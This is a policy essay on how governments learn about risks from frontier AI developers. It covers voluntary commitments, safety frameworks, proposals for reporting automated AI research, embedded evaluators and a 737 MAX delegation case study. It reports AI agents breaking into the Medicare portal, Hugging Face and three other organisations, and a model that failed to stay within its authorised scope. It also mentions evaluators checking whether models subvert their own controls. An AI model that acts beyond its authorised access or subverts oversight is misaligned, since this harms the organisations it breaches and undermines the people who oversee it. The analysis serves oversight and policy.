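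In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and share information about risks with governments and each other. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the companies had done to keep these promises by the end of 2024.

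They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published. Two authors scored every answer independently, agreeing on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government, because of their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies got credit for belonging to a forum where they could share information, because all had joined a government-run consortium. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government anything that was not already public.

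Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, about 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that figure does not match its scores for individual companies.

These scores measure disclosure more than behaviour. A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had not promised to publish any, except under one commitment on public reporting. A firm may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights or what it tells officials. The scores can also overstate how well companies did. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92%, partly because companies without models that generate them got full marks.

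Still, the government had asked for promises without arranging for anyone to check them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording and some form of public verification, such as a report from each company six months after it signs.

### What a written policy can show

Outsiders can compare a company's later conduct with its published framework. They can see which dangers the company named, who was supposed to decide, and whether the company changed the rules shortly before an awkward decision, but they cannot tell from the document whether staff ran the tests properly or whether the chief executive took the results seriously.

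Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study would give a low score to a company with careful staff and a vague policy, and a high score to one that published detailed promises and ignored them. xAI, for example, had committed to share the results of its evaluations, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. Companies can also run their tests badly, and outsiders know of one case because Anthropic disclosed it. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

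### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI provided the best evidence that a developer will apply its framework even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. The company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also covers one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

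OpenAI disclosed in August that Astra might meet this description, then paused part of its training for two weeks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the version it began to release two days later refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

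A company that cared only about sales would probably have done none of this. No law required OpenAI to rate its own product Critical, and an ambitious executive could have found reasons to rate Astra only High.

OpenAI nevertheless kept control of what the label meant, because it judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough for development to resume. On 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI declared Astra Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework.

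The timing may also have encouraged candour. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and officials, journalists and rival companies were all watching, so the chance of discovery (p in the inequality c < pF) was unusually high. A developer that reached the same threshold in a quieter year would have had less reason to declare it.

The written rules had less influence on OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The closest item in the company's framework is a model's tendency to undermine the safeguards placed on it, which OpenAI lists as a research subject without setting a threshold for it. The decision was therefore largely a judgement by the company's leaders. It seems to have been responsible, but other leaders could have read the same results and released the model without clearly breaking a rule.

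The public also heard about both decisions. If a company's leaders decide that a worrying result falls just short of a threshold, that decision may never attract attention.

### Who knows enough to judge?

Developers justify writing these standards mainly by arguing that nobody else knows enough to do it. There is a good deal of truth in this. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for even its own board to approve each one. A public agency with a formal rule-making process would have fallen behind much sooner. Some of the evidence also exists only inside the company. For instance, Google may use its own progress in speeding up AI research to judge whether a model has reached the threshold for that ability.

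As with pathogen research, this is a better argument for letting developers draft the standards than for making them the only judges of their own compliance. An outsider needs access to the model and the skill to test it to check a result. Government testers in the United States and Britain have had both for some unreleased models, although CAISI's small budget limits how much it can check. Aviation regulators let manufacturers certify much of their own work but keep the legal authority to review it.

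Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

Expertise also does not settle how much risk the public should bear, as the dispute over the ferret experiments showed. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had hardly begun to consider this question. None scored above 10% on seeking outside guidance about its risk tolerance, or as high as 25% on defining that tolerance.

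A government could let developers write their own tests and thresholds but require them to notify the agency as soon as a test score passed an alert level, before their executives had decided what the score meant. Google already uses alert levels internally, but it can also base them on expert opinion, which a rule meant to limit discretion would have to exclude. The agency would need to see the testing plan and any change to the alert level, since a developer could otherwise avoid sending notices by skipping a test or raising the level. Under this rule, the enzyme team's leader would send the agency a score. She could add that she thought the result was a curiosity, and a government chemist could disagree.

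## Proposals to report automated AI research inside the laboratories

Developers increasingly use their models to build better models. The models write code for training runs, propose experiments and analyse the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for this ability in their safety frameworks. But a government is less likely to hear about this ability than about an ability to hack, because a company can benefit from automated research without releasing the model.

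*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all AI research by 2028. The evidence that AI is already speeding up progress is mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but as of August 2026 the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration.

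### Why the usual triggers come too late

Suppose a laboratory finishes model A in January and uses it to design experiments for model B. B is ready in April and helps to build model C by July. The laboratory releases only C, in October. Under a reporting rule tied to release, the government would learn about C nine months after A began the work, and might never learn about A or B.

Transfer and incident triggers would also miss A and B if both stayed inside the laboratory and the research went as planned, even if it led to a model the laboratory couldn't control. A compute threshold might catch the training of all three, but no one could tell from the number of operations what the laboratory then used A for. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use come closest, but the Institute for Progress points out that they need not include anything specific to automated research.

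In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that a late notice could be useless. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, so a developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted them all. Barnett therefore wants governments to know before anyone builds a model that can automate AI research. This is hard to arrange because, as he also says, nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it. An early notice could describe only the developer's plans and the abilities of its previous model.

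### What the proposals would require

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks, what incidents occur and what principles they train their models to follow. It also wants companies to publish how well AI performs research tasks, how often people review its work, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. These figures would best show how far a company had automated its research, but the Institute does not recommend requiring them by law.

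For compulsory reporting, the Institute relies largely on bills already in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Read literally, "when unprompted" could exclude the ordinary case, in which a researcher asks the model to do the work.

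At a minimum, Barnett proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips, with protection for whistleblowers. He does not set a threshold for the reports. His further options include staff interviews and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets the most specific triggers for reporting. Hastings-Woodhouse designed them for a project under the direct control of the United States government, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. Technical teams would report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and each time "effective compute" grew by a set factor. This measure counts gains from better algorithms as extra computing power. By her account, the companies' own frameworks in 2025 called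 for new tests at every doubling (OpenAI), fourfold increase (Anthropic) or sixfold increase (Google DeepMind). Over a hundredfold increase, reporting at these steps would produce six, three and two reports respectively.

Her most useful idea for a private laboratory is to set the thresholds for reporting well below those for a pause. Most reports would then not stop the work, as under the 2014 pathogen policy, so scientists would have less reason to avoid reporting. The list of abilities will be difficult to write, and she says it will take a significant research effort.

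In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for four risks, including automated research, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under this proposal, an agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He compared this to inspecting aircraft before they ship, so a model that is never released might escape it. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding independent evaluators in the laboratories, which companies can do without waiting for a law.

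| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institute for Progress, voluntary part | None | AI capabilities and how far each company has automated research | The public | Outsiders can study the trend |
| Institute for Progress, compulsory part (FRONTIER Act) | A regular date, or a critical safety incident | Risks from internal use, and incidents | The federal government | Officials can prepare a response |
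| Barnett | Not specified | Capabilities, incidents and chips | Governments | Helps them decide when to restrain AI development |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A regular date, growth in effective compute, or a listed ability | Results of specified tests | The project's board, White House or agency officials, and its audit and risk teams | Closer scrutiny, and a pause at a higher threshold |
| Amodei, September 2026 | None, since evaluators are on site | Risks, incidents and company practices | The public, after redactions | Bad publicity |

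### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

A reporting law might use the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic has published, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings behind these estimates.

A regulator could conclude fairly safely that the share had risen a lot. Let s be the true share, f the fraction of human-led work that the rater wrongly credits to Claude, and m the fraction of Claude-led work that it misses. Then

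measured share = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

Unless the rater missed nearly everything Claude led, the February figure means that f was at most about 1%. If f was still 1% in August, wrong credit explains about one percentage point of the 26%, and the true share was at least 25%. But f may have risen, because people and Claude probably shared more of the work by August, and a rater inclined to favour Claude would have had more doubtful cases to decide.

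The regulator could conclude much less about speed. Suppose the index measures the time people would have needed for the work, and Claude does its share ten times as fast. Suppose also that the tasks follow one another and nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, holds them up. If Claude led 26% of the work, a 100-day project would take 74 days of human-led work and 2.6 days of Claude's, so research would go about 1.3 times as fast. If Claude led 90%, the project would take 19 days, so research would go more than five times as fast. The move from 26% to 90% would therefore speed up research far more than the move from 1% to 26%.

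If a law made 25% the trigger for government involvement, the share that companies report would probably change. Suppose Claude led 260 of a company's 1,000 tasks, or 26%. The company could have a researcher approve the plans for 20 of them, count those as human-led, and report 24%. A high figure may now help a company impress investors, but under such a law the company would have a reason to prefer a low one. The published share could fall while the research went on as before.

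The agency could avoid this problem by collecting the figure every quarter, without a threshold. It would still need to set the definition itself and have outsiders rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the company's ratings. It could also ask how the company divides its computing power between training, other research and customers, as the Institute for Progress suggests. Those amounts leave less room for judgement than the word "leads".

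Spending on computing is also a flawed measure because it depends on prices. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices it charges customers. If OpenAI halved those prices, the figure would halve without any change in the research. OpenAI says it plans to keep publishing such information even if no law requires it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that this kind of information depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

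### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator could check such figures against the work itself. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

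Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter a good deal, because automated research might produce a better one.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

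Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan. The pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is much narrower and involves four organisations.

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, which is one of the main dangers of automated research.
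- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

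Apollo's staff may talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it found that such a model was sabotaging research, the public report would not include the finding. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the full report.

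In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose to run it, but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He also fears that OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators, will discourage other staff from talking.

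### Secrets, leaks and inexpert officials

Companies' first objection is that reports would expose trade secrets. The Institute for Progress replies that most frontier companies in America and China probably know the general technical facts already, and that the public interest in company figures outweighs the commercial cost. This is convincing for a single percentage like Anthropic's but less so for a breakdown of computing power, because a company that suddenly doubled the computing power it used for one training method would show its rivals that the method worked. The Institute accepts that some breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication and that only the government should see some sensitive information.

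A government file on every laboratory's methods would attract spies. Embedded evaluation reduces this risk, because evaluators can work on the company's premises and equipment and take out only their conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Barnett thinks some sharing with foreign states is desirable. He suggests that America and China exchange updates on their internal AI capabilities, so that each can judge how close the other is to a dangerous system.

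The agency might also fail to understand what it receives. The Institute for Progress wants to raise CAISI's annual budget from $10 million to at least $84 million and let it station staff inside the companies. Even the specialists who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a colleague from another non-profit, had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More money would help, but an agency would probably also have to rely on AI to read the records of AI research, and then check a sample by hand.

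The objection about centralised control is harder to answer. If officials learned that one company had nearly automated its research, they might try to take it over. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a congressional commission has already urged a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. The Institute for Progress replies that ignorance is also dangerous, because a company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's could gain great power without the public knowing. It adds that a frightened government might impose something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. A company that expects a takeover will still count it as part of c, the cost of reporting in c < pF. Congress could lower c by limiting in advance what officials may do with a report.

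### Does an embedded evaluator leave the developer free?

METR's staff can see Anthropic's research but cannot choose its projects or stop a training run, so Anthropic mostly keeps its research autonomy. Observation may still influence the research. A team might drop an experiment that would look reckless in a published report, which is partly the purpose of having evaluators. The team might also discuss the experiment where the evaluators can't see it, which would undermine that purpose.

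Anthropic has compared the arrangement to placing resident examiners in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also work for regulators that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

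A law could require embedded evaluators to tell an agency when they saw a specified level of automation. The developer would then no longer decide how to classify its own work, but it could continue the research. Its autonomy would shrink only if the agency could act on the notice. The Institute for Progress outlines one such arrangement, in which government guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power from automated research to safety work or new applications. The Institute does not think this intervention is justified yet, and if it ever is, the Institute wants the companies to stay commercially viable. The government would still be influencing what a laboratory studied and how fast it worked.

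## Boeing, the aviation regulator and the 737 MAX

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic but have a different employer, whereas Boeing employs some of the people who certify its aircraft for the American government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on these employees when it approved the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of a jet from the 1960s. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that the FAA had not properly understood repeatedly pushed the nose down.

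A new airliner needs prior approval, so the FAA has much more power over Boeing than any American agency has over an AI developer. But the FAA did not itself examine every part of the MAX. It relied on Boeing to notify it of what was new or dangerous.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 44702(d), lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate to a qualified private person. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a company can set up a unit to do this work. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. Its members, often called authorised representatives, receive their salaries from Boeing. They check whether designs and finished aircraft meet the FAA's rules, and can approve them on the agency's behalf.

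The FAA makes the final decision on a new design and any findings it chooses not to delegate. It also supervises Boeing's unit, decides how much training pilots need, and can ground aircraft in service or order changes to them. During the MAX project, a single FAA office had to supervise Boeing's unit and assess the parts of the design that the agency had not delegated.

The agency handed more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* describes government charts in which Boeing's share of the certification plan rose from about a third to nearly 90% in three years.

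FAA engineers needed to know which parts of the aircraft carried the most risk before they could decide what to delegate. They relied on Boeing to tell them which changes were significant, and Boeing did not flag the software, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. So even a licensing system can depend on companies to classify the risks of their own products.

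### How MCAS grew

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a slightly different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

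Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make, and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, the company extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. It rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds.

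The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) reconstructed how the FAA certified the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) added evidence from Boeing's internal records. Together, the two accounts show how little the relevant FAA officials knew.

| When | What Boeing did or knew | What the FAA knew |
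| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic" | House investigators found no evidence that Boeing's authorised staff told the agency |
| 2012 and 2013 | Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings but did not emphasise it | Officials heard about MCAS as a modification of an older system |
| 2016 | Boeing increased MCAS's power | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training did not |
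| A few months before approval in March 2017 | Boeing submitted its risk assessment | The FAA relied on Boeing's findings |
| January 2019 | One MAX had already crashed | FAA engineers analysed MCAS in detail for the first time |

Boeing had a reason to play MCAS down. At a meeting in 2013, its staff decided to present it as part of an existing function called speed trim, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so a frank account of MCAS could have cost Boeing $100 million for every hundred aircraft, which is a very large value of c in the inequality c < pF.

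### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the cut-off switches, so the next day's crew did not know what had worked. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

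On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

### Failures to notify and failures to act

When Boeing increased MCAS's power, it submitted no certification documents notifying the FAA of the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The Columbian reports that an FAA reviewer, unaware of the increase, recommended delegating approval of the system to Boeing. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the system.

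Some of these omissions were deliberate. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training about how MCAS worked. (A jury later acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

Other information never reached the FAA because nobody had to send it. House investigators acknowledge that Boeing had no obligation to share the ten-second simulator test, but call its failure to do so inexcusable. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later combined in both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences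 of reporting it.

But the FAA also failed to use what it knew. Its flight-test staff had learned of the 2016 change, but the information did not reach the engineers who needed it. Better notification by Boeing would have helped only if the FAA had also passed the information on to them. The engineers might have demanded a second sensor or a weaker system, but the staff who did know apparently saw no reason to stop the project.

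The failure to act is clearer after the Lion Air crash. In November 2018, the FAA warned in an emergency directive that false sensor data could lead to "possible impact with terrain" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). It told pilots to use existing procedures and let the aircraft keep flying. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency judged that the directive would contain the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. It did not ground the MAX until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

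The House report should be read with some caution, because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it and Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The two sides disagreed less than this suggests, since Republican leaders said that the FAA had followed its process but needed to re-examine its assumptions. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the FAA still misunderstood MCAS. This is a harder problem for anyone designing a notification duty than a simple breach would be, because stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have been enough.

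### The 2020 law and the door plug

When the FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it made the compliance findings on the design changes itself, HSToday reports. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and of any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. They must also report later changes. These rules would probably have covered the 2016 increase and the ten-second test.

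The Act also requires the FAA to approve each authorised representative who makes the judgements, and bars the company from interfering with their work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) reported that its chairman, Peter DeFazio, had promised to press the agency to carry out the law without delay. The inspector general's office still lists two of his 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the rule that lets a new version of an old aircraft avoid some current requirements.

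On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing and that Boeing had no record of workers removing the plug during assembly. A duty to disclose design changes could not have revealed the error, because the factory had failed to follow a sound design.

The following month, an expert panel that Congress created in the 2020 law reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to give managers fewer chances to retaliate against authorised representatives, but the panel found that managers could still do so through pay and furlough rankings.

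The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month after the accident. It later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In one case, the agency said, a Boeing employee pressed an authorised representative to sign off an aircraft that the representative thought did not meet the standards. A production cap presumably worries Boeing's executives far more than a fine of that size.

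### What Boeing got back

The FAA took back one valuable part of the authority it had delegated to Boeing, the right to issue airworthiness certificates, but it never ended delegation altogether. Each finished aircraft needs one of these certificates before delivery, in addition to the FAA's approval of the design. The agency stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after problems with production quality.

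In September 2025 the FAA began a trial in which Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the agency found production quality comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all aircraft of both types. The agency still audits and inspects the factories. It had already renewed the Boeing unit's wider authority for three years in May 2025. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) calls progress on factory quality and regulators' trust crucial to Boeing's plans to increase production.

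Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the same factories built both groups of aircraft. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they would probably have reported fewer problems than the FAA's inspectors. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so the results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in 2028, when deliveries are late and nobody from the FAA is doing the same job the following week.

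### The case for delegation

The FAA would need far more engineers to check every drawing and every aircraft itself, and many of the people who know a new system best already work for its manufacturer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, notes that most aviation authorities delegate for this reason. It concludes that extensive delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the agency stays sufficiently involved. The team found that the FAA had too few experienced specialists and too little awareness of MCAS to judge Boeing's work on the MAX independently.

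Air travel also became very safe under this system. In the five years before the review, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. This record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with safety, though pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance crews also deserve credit for it. The record is weaker evidence about how much an agency can safely delegate. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 43% of the aviation-safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much.

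### What would work for AI

An AI laboratory could easily repeat the 2016 mistake. Suppose the enzyme team reports its toxin result, and a government chemist agrees that the model is little better than published methods. Six months later, further training improves the model's toxin designs fourfold. The chemist's opinion now applies only to the earlier model, just as FAA engineers had based theirs on a weaker version of MCAS. A notification duty should therefore require a new notice whenever a change undermines the tests behind the old one, and an official should be responsible for getting the new notice to everyone who relied on those tests.

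The agency should receive alarming test results as well as the company's conclusions. Boeing could rate a false activation as "major" while withholding a "catastrophic" simulator run from the regulator. AI developers who judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold could likewise withhold a bad test score.

An agency might also authorise some of a laboratory's employees to report directly to it. The MAX case shows that a title gives such employees little protection while their managers control their pay. Auditors hired by AI companies have a milder version of the same problem. The FAA's trial would be easier to run with AI, because a company and an agency can each test an exact copy of a model and compare their results, whereas two inspectors can't check the same aircraft under identical conditions.

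Other parts of the system depend on features particular to aviation. An authorised representative at Boeing applies rules that engineers have refined over decades, including a common scale for how bad a failure would be. Someone in the same job at an AI laboratory would have no agreed scale. Settled rules can also be wrong, and the joint review recommended re-examining the standards for how fast pilots respond, because several alarms at once may slow them down. Physical inspection is also more reliable than testing a model, because an inspector can look behind a panel and see whether it has its bolts, while a tester who finds no dangerous ability may have asked the wrong questions.

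The FAA can also ground every American 737 MAX within hours. A developer can similarly switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them.

Finally, Boeing's authorised staff exercise a power that belongs to the FAA, so the agency could take back part of it in 2019 and return it in stages once the company's work improved. AI developers in the United States mostly classify their own models because no law gives that job to anyone else. An agency that lost confidence in a developer's judgement would have no delegated authority to withdraw.

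## How quickly governments were told of the AI incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser) broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened files that were not public. OpenAI told the Australian government 83 days later, in an email that officials did not notice until the next day. American law gave the Federal Aviation Administration a right to detailed information about the 737 MAX, although Boeing did not always supply it. Australia had no comparable right over AI developers at the time of the break-in.

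OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. All of these agents worked for the developers themselves, without a public product's usual safeguards. The dates below come from the two companies and, for Medicare, from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges those messages into a timeline.

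| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach | 19 June | Began 11 July | Earliest in April |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | 20 July | 24 July |
| Affected party told | 10 September | 20 July | 27 July (two of the three) |
| Public told | 24 September | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July |
| From breach to discovery | Up to 54 days | 9 days | 85 to 114 days |
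| From discovery to notice | At least 29 days | Same day | 3 days |
| From breach to notice | 83 days | 9 days | 88 to 117 days |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The delay was 83 days with both dates in the same time zone, but counting from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email gives 84. Anthropic's figures are for its earliest incident and cover a range because the company gives only the month.

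Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had been involved in breaches in May, about four months earlier. How much of that delay was slow disclosure depends on when Google found out.

### Slow to notice or slow to tell

Reporting deadlines can shorten only the wait after a developer discovers an incident. If a 72-hour deadline had covered all three cases, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, but the government would still have waited 57 days. The deadline would have made almost no difference to the other two notices.

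OpenAI explains the first 54 days by saying that it found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it started after the attack on Hugging Face. That is believable for a search of that size, but it does not explain the next 29 days, when OpenAI's security team had already documented the breach. Sam Altman acknowledged to the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that the company had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays a BBC report.

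Anthropic's delay was almost entirely in detection. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular, had misunderstood how the tests were set up. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The incidents had gone unnoticed since April mainly because nobody had looked, and Anthropic accepts that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped.

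For Hugging Face, it is harder to say when OpenAI "knew". The company connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, but its staff had seen signs of trouble long before, as OpenAI sets out in its technical report:

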